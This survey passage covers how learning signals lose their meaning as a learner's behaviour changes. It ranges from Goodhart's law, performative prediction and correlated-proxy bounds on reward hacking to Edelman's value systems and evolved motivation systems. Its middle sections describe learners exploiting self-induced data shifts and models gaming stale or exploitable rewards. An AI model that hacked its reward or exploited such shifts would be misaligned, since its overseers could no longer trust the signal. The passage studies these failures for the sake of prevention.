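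*REAL* (2026) deliberately makes the reward depend on the model's parameters. The usual formula for improving a policy assumes the reward does not depend on them, so it needs an extra term for their effect on the reward. In *REAL*, this term trains the model's final score towards a known correct answer. The robot had no known correct answer to keep its estimate accurate.

### Is drift a case of Goodhart's law?

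The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people try to use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The robot's decline fits this description. The paper distinguishes four types of Goodhart effect, not all of which involve drift.

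Random error in a measure is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If the measure equals the goal plus random error, the candidates with the highest scores tend to be ones whose errors raised their scores. When goal and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a candidate that scores two points above the mean is on average only one point above the mean on the goal. This is not drift, because the relationship between the measure and the goal has not changed.

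In the extremal type, selection pushes the system into states where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read accurately up to the speed it was designed for and too low beyond that. The robot's estimate was accurate for the states that its original behaviour produced, which did not include large circles around the lamp. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a related explanation for learned rewards. A reward model that cannot represent human judgement exactly may fit the texts it learned from as well as possible but still fit poorly the texts that a later policy produces. Even unlimited data from the original source would not solve this.

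Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a planner uses wind speeds to site windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. The robot's steering is part of the causal path from distance to sensor reading, so changing the steering is this kind of intervention. The robot's failure counts as extremal if we track the full state of the world, because selection moved the robot into unfamiliar states. If we track only the sensor readings, it counts as causal, because selection changed what those readings meant.

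Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals, such as people who breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The robot's world had no such agent.

Drift that results from optimising a signal is therefore a Goodhart effect, usually extremal or causal. Drift can also occur when nothing optimises the signal. For example, a robot that learned a new gait to save power could make a distance estimate inaccurate, even though the estimate played no part in the learning. Goodhart's law would not predict this change, but it would still appear in the meaning term.

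In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimising the measure does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. The strong form tends to occur when very large discrepancies are not too rare.

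### Performative prediction

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative because they influence what they predict. They study what happens when an institution repeatedly retrains a model on data that its previous model helped to produce.

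Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a data point z, retraining chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model. Three quantities determine whether retraining is sure to get there:

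- The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues measure the change in the data by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, and require it to be at most ε times the distance between the two models' parameters.
- The smoothness β limits how strongly a change in a data point affects the slope of the loss.
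- The strong convexity γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model. A high γ means that the data pin the best model down firmly.

Retraining two different models leaves them at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. When ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, and repeated retraining converges on a single stable model. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable model to less than a thousandth of its initial value. In a simulated credit-scoring task where applicants adjusted details such as their number of open credit lines, retraining converged within a few rounds when sensitivity was low and failed to converge when it was high.

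Retraining can fail if any of the condition's assumptions is dropped. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than one half, and 1 otherwise. With repeated retraining, the prediction then alternates between 0 and 1 for ever. In practice, outcomes often jump at a threshold like this, for example when a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off.

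### Why a stable end point may be worthless

A model is stable if, on the data it produces, no other model has a lower loss. Another model might still do much better on the data that it would itself produce. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it produces, and show that stable and optimal models can differ.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which the only stable model is the worst one possible. In a version with simple numbers, θ lies between −1 and 1, every data point equals 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. Here β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, so retraining is certain to converge. At θ = 1, the loss is −0.25. Retraining changes θ to 0.75, which would reduce the loss to about −0.28 if the data stayed the same. But the data shift once the new model is in use,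 and the loss rises to about −0.14. Further rounds move θ towards 0, where the loss is 0, the highest that any model in the range produces.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, *Performative Prediction*, splits a new model's loss into its loss on the data that the current model produces and the additional change in loss when the data respond to it. The survey associates the first part with learning and the second with steering. In the example, the first retraining step gains 0.03 through learning and loses 0.14 through steering. This resembles the split into occupancy and meaning, but steering covers any change in the data, including a change in how often each condition occurs.

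*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be well calibrated on the data its own predictions bring about, even within many subgroups, and still have the highest possible loss.

These results assume a better-informed learner than the light-seeking robot. The bank eventually finds out who defaulted, whereas the robot never received its true distance, only the estimate. The robot's large circle was close to a stable end point in a looser sense, since the estimate was already near its maximum and there was little selection pressure to change the behaviour. For such a learner, convergence is even weaker evidence of success than it is for the bank.

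### Learners that change their own data

A recommendation system can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making its users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a learner's data that its own behaviour causes. They divide it into covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur, and concept shift, a change in the outcomes that go with a given input. If inputs are sensory conditions and outcomes are task performance, covariate shift corresponds to the occupancy term and concept shift to the meaning term.

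Such shifts can be desirable, as when a good collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. Krueger and colleagues are concerned with learners that exploit a shift their designers did not want them to use, and they built small tests to detect this behaviour.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting zero for each minimises the current error, but predicting more than 0.5 for the second makes the first less variable at the next step and so reduces later errors. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts predictions to reduce the current error, passed the test by staying near zero. Learners often failed under population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst fifth of a group of learners with copies from the best fifth. Copying favoured learners that had benefited from their own earlier influence. The measure of error was the same in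 both cases, so changing the learning procedure was enough to change what a low error indicated.

The researchers also simulated a news site on which seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the selection visited less often. Population-based training produced more accurate recommendations sooner, but also faster and larger changes in users' interests. At equal accuracy, it had a larger effect on users only when accuracy was above about 60 per cent. The simulation shows that a stronger optimiser can make more use of such a response from users, but not that real users respond this way, because the researchers built the response in. Rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's influence went to others, largely solved the problem in the small tests but did not work well on the simulated news site.

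### Rewards and data that respond to the policy

A language model's reward depends on its own behaviour if, for example, each answer earns 1 when it matches the most common of the model's answers and 0 otherwise. Suppose half the answers give the same wrong result, 40 per cent are right and the rest are scattered among other wrong results. The common mistake earns 1 and the right answer earns 0, so 90 per cent of the answers get the wrong reward. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) calls this dependence policy–reward coupling, and proves that a softer rule based on frequency has a lower error when the right answer is the second most common. If each answer in the example instead earns its share of the total, the average error falls from 0.9 to about 0.5, but the common mistake still earns more than the right answer.

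Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that stability is possible even with no limit on how sensitive the data are to the learner, if the institution may choose at random among several models. In the alternating example, choosing between predictions of 0.50 and 0.51 with equal probability is almost stable, because outcomes of 1 and 0 are then equally common and no single prediction fits them noticeably better. Yet the forecast is always about one half, even though the choice of model completely determines the outcome.

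*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), by the same two authors, reduces the number of models an institution has to try out. It also shows that when εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the models in a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture gives a single stable model.

Agents that act over many steps are harder to stabilise, because their policy can affect both the rewards and how one state leads to another. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) proves that a mixture of policies can always reach local stability, which rules out improvements by small adjustments. Global stability, which rules out improvement by any alternative policy, is sometimes impossible even for mixtures. The two notions differ partly in that local stability weights possible improvements by how often the current policies visit each state,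 so a better option in a state they never reach gets no weight.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that earlier work in this area settled for stable but suboptimal policies, and looks for an algorithm that finds the optimal one. Mandal points out that guaranteeing optimality requires further assumptions. All this work on acting agents defines success by the reward, so it does not cover cases where the reward has stopped indicating success.

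### How far behaviour can safely move

The theory of correlated proxies does separate the reward from success. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee that weakens as behaviour moves away from a reference policy:

gain in true reward ≥ r·R − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − R²)

Here r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and R is the new policy's average gain in proxy reward. Gains in proxy and true reward are both in standard deviations under the reference policy. The quantity χ² measures how much the policies differ in the share of time they spend on each combination of state and action. If the proxy gain is one standard deviation, the guaranteed gain in true reward is positive until χ² reaches about 5.3 when r is 0.9, but only until it reaches about 1.3 when r is 0.5.

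Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising this difference in time spent, whereas the usual penalty in language-model training compares the probabilities of individual actions. Slight changes to the robot's connections led to a completely different path, which illustrates why the choice of penalty matters.

The guarantee applies only while the new policy stays within states and actions that the reference policy sometimes produces. Elsewhere, the correlation places no limit on how low the true reward might be. A penalty limits how far the policy moves but, as *Controllable AI* (2026) says of language models, "does not repair a stale or exploitable reward". Someone still has to estimate r by comparing the signal with true success under the old behaviour, which the robot could not do for itself.

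## Value systems fixed in advance and value systems that learn

A learner that can't compare its signal with true success might still be safe if the signal was sound from the start and learning had no way to alter it. One way to do this is to build the system that produces the signal before learning begins and shield it from everything that learning changes. In animals, evolution would have to build it. Gerald Edelman's theory of the brain relies on this arrangement, and he and his colleagues tried it in a long series of simulations and robots.

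### Neuronal group selection

Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, sets out the theory of neuronal group selection, which he first proposed in 1978. A neuronal group is hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. As a brain grows, cells divide, migrate and die in ways that genes do not fully determine, so each region has many slightly different groups, and no two brains have the same fine wiring. Experience then strengthens the connections in some groups and weakens them in others. Edelman compares this to natural selection, except that a successful circuit gains stronger connections instead of more offspring. Constant two-way signalling between brain areas, which he calls reentry, coordinates the groups that experience has strengthened in each area.

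Value systems supply the criterion that selection needs. In a 1992 passage reproduced in the blog post *Neural Value Systems And Language* (2019), Edelman places these systems in structures such as the hypothalamus and parts of the midbrain, separate from the areas that categorize perceptions. Learning can therefore change perception and movement without changing the standard of success set by evolution.

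Olaf Sporns and Edelman applied the theory to reaching in 1993. Two joints are enough to position the hand on a flat surface, so an arm with four can reach most targets in infinitely many postures. The physiologist Nikolai Bernstein had asked how the nervous system settles on one. In Edelman's account, the arm makes varied movements and the value system for reaching reinforces the successful ones; the nervous system doesn't calculate the joint angles.

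Darwin III, a computer simulation with one movable eye and a four-jointed arm, learned to reach in this way. At first its arm set off in all directions, but after training it moved towards the target. The eye learned to follow objects under an even simpler value, "seeing is better than not seeing". Whenever light strongly stimulated the centre of the retina, the simulation strengthened the connections that had recently been active. Its successor, Darwin IV, controlled a real wheeled robot that learned to track a light and sort coloured blocks.

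Darwin III's behaviour never settled into a pattern when the researchers removed its value networks, and Darwin IV failed at its tasks when they cut its value circuits. If learning requires a value signal, removing the signal will stop learning regardless of what it indicates. The tests therefore show that these designs needed the signal, but not that it would have remained a good guide if learning had been free to change more of the behaviour. They also do not show how infants learn to reach. Schoner (2019) writes that little is known about how developing children coordinate so many muscles.

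### How a rigid design keeps the meaning constant

The value that trained Darwin III's eye left little room for drift, because following an object largely consists of keeping it in the centre of the retina. Few tasks have a sensor that measures success so directly, so for other tasks the designer has to restrict what learning can change. *Multilevel analysis of classical conditioning in a behaving real world artifact* (Verschure, Wray and colleagues, 1995) describes the rigid robot that Rohde and Di Paolo accept as an exception. The robot learned by classical conditioning, in which a neutral cue comes to trigger a response that another stimulus triggers from the start.

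A later robot from Edelman's group illustrates how such restrictions work. *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) describes Darwin VII, which has wheels, a camera, two microphones and a gripper. It moves among metal blocks 6 centimetres across, some with stripes on top and some with blobs. When the gripper closes on a block, it measures how well the block conducts electricity, which the robot's nervous system treats as a taste. Striped blocks conduct well, which counts as a good taste, and blocks with blobs conduct poorly, which counts as a bad one.

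Several design features fix what a taste indicates. The reading comes from a block between the gripper's contacts, so it does not depend on the route the robot took to reach the block. Gripping is a built-in reflex that occurs only when infrared sensors detect an object in the gripper. If learning could control the gripper more freely, the robot might close it on a metal part of its own body and get a good taste indefinitely. The connections from the taste sensors to the value system never change. The connections that steer the robot towards bright objects are also fixed, at strengths the researchers took from an earlier learning experiment.

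Learning can still determine whether the robot approaches a block or backs away, and so how often it tastes each kind. In terms of the earlier formula, learning can change the share of time the robot spends in each condition but can hardly change what a taste indicates.

This constancy is also partly due to how the experimenters defined success. They arbitrarily chose to treat high conductivity as a good taste, and picking up the wrong blocks does the robot no harm. Because the robot's success is defined as a good taste, a good taste always counts as success. An animal can taste something good without benefiting, because sweetness matters to it mainly as a sign of energy, and sweet things can contain none.

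Even so, taste has an advantage over the light sensors in Rohde and Di Paolo's robot. The light sensors' readings depended on which way the robot was facing, so almost any change in steering affected what they indicated. Learning less easily changes what contact sensors indicate. This suggests that a fixed value system is safest when its inputs respond to something that happens to the body, such as food in the mouth or damage to the skin, and least safe when they depend on where the agent points its sensors.

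### The price of a fixed judge

The psychologist Julie Rutkowska objected to value systems of this kind in a 1997 conference paper, which Rohde and Di Paolo quote. She accepted that they may work in specific cases, but considered them fragile and too limited in what they could count as good. She thought more flexible behaviour "requires some more general purpose style of value" than a separate module could provide. She also asked whether such a module was a "vestigial ghost in the machine", a remnant of the inner supervisor that robotics without central planning was supposed to have removed.

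Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, who support value systems, describe a related trade-off in their textbook. A very specific value system leaves the agent little flexibility, while a very general one does too little to narrow down what it should do. The Darwin machines can illustrate both problems. Conductivity reliably identifies good blocks, but it would be useless for learning to avoid a staircase. "Seeing is better than not seeing" applies to any visible object, but it doesn't favour following food over following a lamp.

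Defenders can answer that a fixed standard doesn't imply fixed behaviour. Darwin VII learned its preference for stripes, and if the experimenters had put the stripes on the bad blocks instead, it would have learned to avoid them with the same value system. Sporns and Edelman also suggested that several value systems might interact, or form a hierarchy from general to specific. A broad value could then get learning started in an unfamiliar situation, and narrower ones could refine the result.

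The master value system that Rohde and Di Paolo object to would need another value system to judge it, and so on without end, only if it also had to learn. A defender can say that it does not. But its signal would then have to keep its meaning through every change in the agent's behaviour. This is the original problem again, although perhaps an easier one if the signal comes from taste or pain.

The reply also works better for new means than for new ends. An animal with fixed values can come to like an unfamiliar sign of food, but it is less clear how it could come to value something that serves none of its built-in needs, which is the kind of novelty Rohde and Di Paolo have in mind. *Adaptive Behaviour, Autonomy and Value systems* responds to the demand for generality by proposing a single all-purpose value system based on homeostatic plasticity, in which connections change only while a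 neuron's activity is outside a set range.

### Value systems that learn

Before Rutkowska's critique appeared, Edelman's group had already designed a value system that could learn. In *Value-dependent selection in the brain*, Friston, Tononi and colleagues (1994) let the value signal change the connections leading into the value system. Some inputs still had innate value, meaning that they activated the system from the beginning. Others started out neutral and acquired value by occurring with inputs that already had it.

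The simulated nervous system built by Friston and colleagues first learned to turn its eye so that an object fell on the centre of the retina, and it did this better when the inputs to its value system could also change. They then used second-order conditioning, in which a new cue gains value from a cue whose own value was learned. The model learned to tell sounds apart without any direct reward, even when the experimenters added a slight punishment. Acquired value can therefore outweigh innate value, at least when the innate signal is weak. This makes the system more flexible, but it is also the first sign that innate value may no longer control the system.

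Acquired value could also help a robot keep avoiding things. Once a robot has learned to avoid bad-tasting objects, it no longer tastes them. If only taste could activate its value system, nothing would reinforce the avoidance, and it might fade. But if the sight of the objects has acquired value, seeing them can activate the value system and keep the avoidance going.

The technical supplement to *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (2007) gives the learning rule for Darwin VII, whose value system also combines fixed and learned inputs. For a connection of strength c from unit j to unit i, the change in each step is

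Δc = V · [ η · sⱼ · B(sᵢ) − ε · (c − c₀) ]

Here sⱼ and sᵢ are the activities of the sending and receiving units, between 0 and 1, and η sets the speed of learning. The function B is positive when the receiving unit's activity is above a threshold and negative when it is weaker, and the threshold itself shifts with recent activity. The last term pulls the connection back towards its initial strength c₀ at a rate set by ε. (The printed formula has sᵢ where sⱼ appears here, but Edelman writes that the sending unit's activity also governs the change.)

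V comes from the value system, which the supplement calls area S:

V(d) = 1 + f(d) · [S + (d − 1) · V(d − 1)] / d

In this formula, S is the average activity of the value system and d counts the steps since it became active, from 1 to 9. The factor f(d) rises from 0.1 to 1 and falls back to 0.1. If S stayed at its maximum of 1, V would start at 1.1, peak at about 3.4 in the sixth step and then decline. A step lasts about 200 milliseconds, so the peak comes roughly a second after the taste.

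V never drops below 1, so some learning takes place even when the value system is inactive. Because V multiplies both terms in the brackets, it scales how much a connection changes, by up to about three times, but doesn't determine whether the connection gets stronger or weaker. Good and bad tastes both activate area S, so a high V indicates only that something important is happening. Fixed links from the taste sensors to two motor areas, one for approach and one for avoidance, determine which response the robot learns.

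When the robot grips a striped block, the good taste activates the approach area while the visual area is responding to the stripes, and the rule strengthens the connection between the two. It also strengthens the connection from the visual area to area S. The researchers trained seven versions of the robot with the same overall anatomy but different random wiring. After ten encounters with each kind of block, the robots responded correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, gripping striped blocks and backing away from those with blobs before tasting them.

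### What anchors acquired value

The unchanging links from taste do the most to limit drift. However much value the robot's visual areas have acquired, a real taste still activates area S and the correct motor area just as it did at the start. The pull towards c₀ also helps, because it gradually erases learned connections that experience no longer supports.

Both safeguards require the robot to keep tasting blocks. After training, the sight of a blob is enough to activate area S, so V is high even though the robot has tasted nothing. The same sight activates the avoidance area. Because the blob and the avoidance occur together while V is high, the rule may maintain the connection that caused the avoidance, even though the robot hasn't checked how the block tastes.

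The visual categories can also change through learning, because experience alters connections within the robot's visual system. In Friston and colleagues' model, learning under the value signal strengthened the sensory units' responses to valuable cues. So a value system can change the perceptions that supply its acquired inputs, and learning then changes part of the rule that computes the value signal.

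Darwin X, a later robot, included an explicit correction for mistaken predictions. It had to find a platform that its camera couldn't see but that an infrared sensor could detect at close range. Over 16 trials in a room with coloured strips on the walls, nine versions of the robot reduced their median search time from 532 seconds in the first four trials to 224 in the last four. Detecting the platform activated the value system from the start. Through learning, a simulated hippocampus that responded to places in the room came to activate it too.

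The correction signal in Darwin X is

- R⁺(t) − S(t − τ) when the robot finds the platform,
- S(t − τ) − R⁻(t) when it hits a wall,
- S(t) − S(t − τ) at all other times.

R⁺ and R⁻ are the built-in signals for the platform and the wall, and τ is 13 steps, or about 2.6 seconds. If the value system's activity was 0.6 shortly before the robot found the platform, the correction is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which strengthens the connections involved. As the prediction improves, the correction shrinks towards zero.

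Without the built-in signals, this rule only compares predictions with one another. A robot moving within a region where S stayed at 0.9 would get a correction of zero, even if the region contained no platform. Many versions of the rule multiply the newer prediction by a number slightly below 1, so that a steady prediction without reward produces a negative correction and declines. The rule for Darwin X has no such factor and relies instead on the slow return to initial strengths.

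Other value systems respond directly to missing rewards. *Neuromodulation and plasticity in an autonomous robot* (2002) describes a robot whose value signal, modelled on the brain's dopamine and noradrenaline systems, learned to produce a precisely timed negative response when an expected reward was late or absent. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague had described a similar pattern in monkeys in 1997. Dopamine cells that first responded to juice came to respond to the cue that predicted it, and they briefly stopped firing if the juice did not arrive. Such a signal protects well against outdated values, but only if the agent goes where the reward should be.

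### When behaviour cuts off the anchor

Acquired positive values are more exposed to correction than acquired negative ones. A robot that likes stripes approaches striped blocks and tastes them, so every approach tests the preference. A robot that dislikes blobs backs away from them and learns nothing about how they taste. Darwin X's behaviour was of the first kind. When the experimenters removed the platform, it concentrated its search where the platform had been, which was also the best place to discover that it was gone.

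Suppose the experimenters swapped the tastes of the two kinds of block after training. Darwin VII would soon learn that stripes now taste bad, because it would still be gripping them. It would learn that blobs taste good mainly by gripping one by mistake, and if it avoided blobs perfectly it would never learn this. If it wrongly gripped one avoided block in ten, it would need about a hundred encounters to get ten informative tastes, compared with ten encounters during the original training. Edelman mentions that the experiments included such reversals, but gives no figures for them.

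This can happen even if the world doesn't change. If one striped block in ten tastes bad by chance, a robot that decides after a single taste will wrongly avoid stripes one time in ten, and by avoiding them it will miss the tastes that could correct the mistake. A robot that waits for ten tastes and goes with the majority will wrongly avoid stripes less than once in 6,000 times. Slow learning is therefore a safeguard too, although it is dangerous for an animal when the first bad taste might be poison.

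Designers can also make the agent keep sampling. Darwin X chose its headings partly at random, with odds that depended on activity in its motor area. But the randomness shrank quickly as preferences formed. If one heading's activity was 0.1 below another's, the robot was about 55 times less likely to choose it. Forcing the robot to taste occasionally would keep the anchor in use more reliably, though some of those tastes would be bad.

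An agent with more freedom than Darwin VII could lose contact with the anchor in the opposite way, by seeking the cue instead of what it stands for. If striped patterns activated the value system strongly and learning favoured whatever kept it active, such a robot might stop in front of a striped block and look at it, with no need to close its gripper. The light-seeking robot failed in much the same way when it kept the light on its left instead of approaching it. Darwin VII avoids this failure because its gripping is a reflex and its learning rule does not maximise activity in area S.

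Frequent contact with innate rewards does not prevent every problem. In a robot study by Sporns and colleagues, quoted in the blog post *embedded neuromodulation* (2007), clusters of rewarding objects drew the robot into a narrow range of movements and rapid runs of rewards. The researchers suggest that persistent reward-seeking, including addiction in humans, may arise partly because behaviour gradually reshapes the surroundings while rewards cause lasting changes in the brain. Every reward such a robot receives is genuine by the standard of its built-in value system, but the robot gets less and less experience of anything else.

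## Learning signals that evolve together with behaviour

A robot that has wrongly learned to avoid good food may never correct the mistake by itself. In a population, though, such robots eat less and leave fewer descendants than robots whose learning signals guide them well. If agents inherit their signals, selection can remove the misleading ones. Unlike a value system that its designers shield from learning, an evolved signal may depend on behaviour in any way, as long as the agents that learn from it do well.

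### Why one evaluator has to be innate

The psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested in 1896 that learning can steer evolution. Animals that learn a useful behaviour survive, and their descendants may gradually evolve to perform it from birth. Baldwin assumed that animals repeat what is pleasant and that what is pleasant is good for them. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) points out that pleasure and benefit are different, and that an animal has to evolve the tendency to enjoy what helps it reproduce. The paper calls the mechanism that evaluates an animal's actions its motivation system, which is close to what Edelman calls a value system.

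Batali and Grundy conclude that at least one of an animal's motivation systems must be innate. To learn a motivation system, an animal needs something that determines which changes to it count as improvements, and this would be another motivation system. If the animal had learned that one too, it would have needed yet another, and so on without end.

This argument proves that an unlearned evaluator exists, but not that it is accurate or will stay accurate as behaviour changes. The light-seeking robot's estimator was unlearned, and its meaning still drifted. Selection has to make the evaluator accurate and keep it accurate.

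Some earlier simulations of Baldwin's idea left this step out. In a 1987 model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, each network tried random settings for its unfixed connections until it found the single correct combination. The experimenters' program detected that combination and stopped the search, so the networks needed no motivation system.

### Inherited goals and learned actions

In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) let the evaluator evolve. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe the design in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. Simulated agents live on a grid with food, predators and hiding places, and each agent inherits two neural networks. The evaluation network converts the agent's current state, including what it sees and how much energy it has, into a number for how good that state is. This network's weights stay the same for the agent's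 whole life. The action network chooses one of four moves, and the agent inherits only this network's starting weights.

At every step, the agent compares its new evaluation with the previous one:

reinforcement = V(state now) − V(state one step ago)

A rise in the evaluation network's score strengthens the agent's tendency to repeat its last action, and a fall weakens it. An agent can therefore learn to seek any state that its network scores highly, however useless or dangerous. The experimenters set no fitness formula. Agents die when they run out of energy or meet a predator, and they reproduce once they have enough energy. A network that scored predators highly would soon disappear, because predators would kill the agent that carried it.

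Ackley and Littman measured roughly how long populations lasted before they died out. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, those with learning alone lasted almost as long, and those with evolution alone died out far sooner. This is good evidence that learning was useful, but the small difference between the first two groups makes it weaker evidence that selection improved the learning signal.

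When a gene matters for survival, selection removes most mutations, so the gene stays similar across the population. In earlier generations of Ackley and Littman's agents, the genes for evaluating closeness to food varied little, while those for the starting weights of the action network varied more. Later the pattern reversed. Their explanation is that agents at first needed the inherited goal of being near food in order to learn to approach it. Once their descendants approached food from birth, the goal no longer made much difference, so mutations in its genes could accumulate. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed this effect or measured its strength.

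The same thing happened with avoiding predators. *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, by Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues, quotes Ackley and Littman as writing that a good action network apparently "shielded the maladapted learning network from the fitness function". The rule for computing the signal decayed here because selection had stopped preserving it, whereas in the light-seeking robot the rule stayed the same while its meaning changed.

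### Networks that teach themselves

An agent can also inherit the part of its network that teaches it. In 1993, Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi evolved networks with "auto-teaching" nodes. Each network has one set of outputs that controls movement and another that provides target values for the first. Learning reduces the difference between the two sets.

The teaching outputs respond to what the agent senses, which depends on where it has moved. As learning changes the agent's path, the agent senses different things and so receives different teaching signals. Nobody specified what these signals should be, and they were selected only for their results. Batali and Grundy describe the evolved signals as "unpredictable but nonetheless useful", and report that behaviour which agents at first had to learn became innate over time.

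Nolfi and Floreano point out in *Learning and Evolution* that selection acts on a single number for each lifetime, such as the number of offspring. The individual gets a constant stream of sensory information, but this reveals only very indirectly how well it is doing or how it should change. Evolution can benefit from this stream by turning some of it into a reinforcement or teaching signal.

Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller studied an even simpler case in 1991, in which networks of only three nodes evolved to detect environmental features that correlated with fitness. According to Batali and Grundy, the relationship between the accuracy of the internal reinforcement and the agents' use of it was U-shaped. Greater accuracy can make learning either more or less valuable. An agent can learn nothing from a sense that identifies food no better than chance, but if the sense is always right, it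 could control eating directly and leave little to learn.

### Worlds with sixteen states and four actions

Ackley and Littman's evaluation networks had a fairly easy task, because their inputs included the agent's health and energy. Batali and Grundy wanted to know whether a motivation system could evolve without such obvious clues. Their worlds have four actions and 16 states, which the agent sees only as four-digit binary numbers. One function determines which state follows each action, and another gives every state a fitness value of −1, 0 or +1. The agents never receive these values, so only selection can make their internal signal accurate.

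The researchers compared three worlds:

- In count-flip, each action changes one binary digit. States with exactly two 1s are good, and those with three or four are harmful.
- In mod-inc, an action adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the state's number, starting again from 0 after 15. Fitness repeats in the order −1, 0, +1 from one state to the next.
- In small-world, an action moves the agent one, two or three states forward. States 0, 4, 8 and 12 are good, and the state directly after each of them is harmful.

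They also compared three ways of choosing an action, each with and without learning. The simplest agents have an action network that converts the current state directly into an action. In the learning version, an inherited reinforcement network scores the resulting state. A score above 0.5 counts as success and makes the action more likely, and any other score makes it less likely. A second type of agent predicts the score that each action will bring and usually picks the action with the highest one. The third type predicts the next state and uses its reinforcement network to score that prediction. In every learning version, the reinforcement network stays fixed throughout the agent's life.

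Each population had 60 agents, and each agent met every state once per epoch. Agents without learning lived for one epoch, and learners lived for 100 or 500. Fitness was an average over the whole lifetime, so a learner's early mistakes lowered its fitness. Offspring inherited their parents' original weights, with mutations, but nothing their parents had learned.

The following results are averages over ten runs for the simplest type of agent after 200 generations. The difficulty scores measure how abruptly fitness changes between similar states, how much the results of actions differ, and how much the choice of action affects fitness. The last column is the approximate correlation between the internal signal and true fitness.

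| World | Difficulty of fitness | Difficulty of consequences | Difficulty of choice | Fitness without learning | Fitness with 500 epochs of learning | Signal's correlation with fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.685 | 0.627 | 0.25 |
| Mod-inc | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.447 | 0.499 | 0.4 |
| Small-world | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.441 | 0.632 | 0.7 |

Learning reliably helped only in small-world, where the signal was also the most accurate. Batali and Grundy explain that in small-world it is fairly easy to tell good states from bad ones and to find out where actions lead, but harder to evolve the right action for every state directly. Evolution can therefore supply the evaluation, and learning can do the rest. In the other two worlds, these separate tasks are not much easier than evolving the right actions directly.

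Another experiment shows that the signal becomes more accurate when agents depend on it. The researchers gave every newborn random weights in the network that learns, so that agents could inherit the signal but not behaviour. Among agents that predicted scores, fitness fell sharply, but the signal's correlation with fitness rose above its level in populations that could inherit behaviour. Among the simplest agents, the correlation stayed about the same.

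In small-world, the first generation gained nothing from learning because its learning signals were random, but by generation 20 learning clearly helped. Behaviour also became increasingly innate. In one long run with score-predicting agents, newborns of generation 400 did better than agents of generation 20 had done after 100 epochs of learning.

### Signals that are wrong in useful ways

A correlation of 0.7 still allows many errors. Batali and Grundy examine one of the simplest agents from small-world in detail. The agent's signal is close to 1 for all four good states and low for all four harmful ones, but it is also high for states 2, 10 and 14, which are neutral.

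These errors help the agent. From state 12, two of the actions lead to harmful state 13, and no action leads to a good state. Under the agent's learning rule, each action counts as either a success or a failure, so if the signal were high only for good states, every action from state 12 would count as a failure. The high score for state 14 trains the agent to go there and so avoid state 13. Before learning, the agent's most likely actions led to a good state from 5 of the 16 states and to a harmful one from 4. After learning, these numbers were 10 and 0.

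The pattern of errors also has a simpler explanation. Apart from state 6, the signal is high for even-numbered states and low for odd-numbered ones, so the reinforcement network can produce it from little more than the last binary digit of the state's number. A signal that followed this rule exactly would correlate with fitness at 0.71, about where these populations levelled off. The score-predicting agent that Batali and Grundy analyse evolved almost the same signal, although its learning rule can use intermediate scores. The errors may therefore have persisted partly because the rule was easy to evolve and did little harm.

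Agents that predicted the next state had stranger distortions. In the example from small-world, the agent almost always predicts a state between 8 and 15, even when the real one is between 0 and 7. This does no harm, because fitness in small-world repeats every four states. From state 0, for example, two of the actions lead to harmful state 1. The agent predicts state 9 for both and state 10 for a third action. Its signal is slightly higher for state 10, so it picks the third action and arrives safely in state 2. Many of its other predictions are wrong too. Over the generations, average prediction errors in these populations even increased while fitness improved, although every agent trained on the true outcomes.

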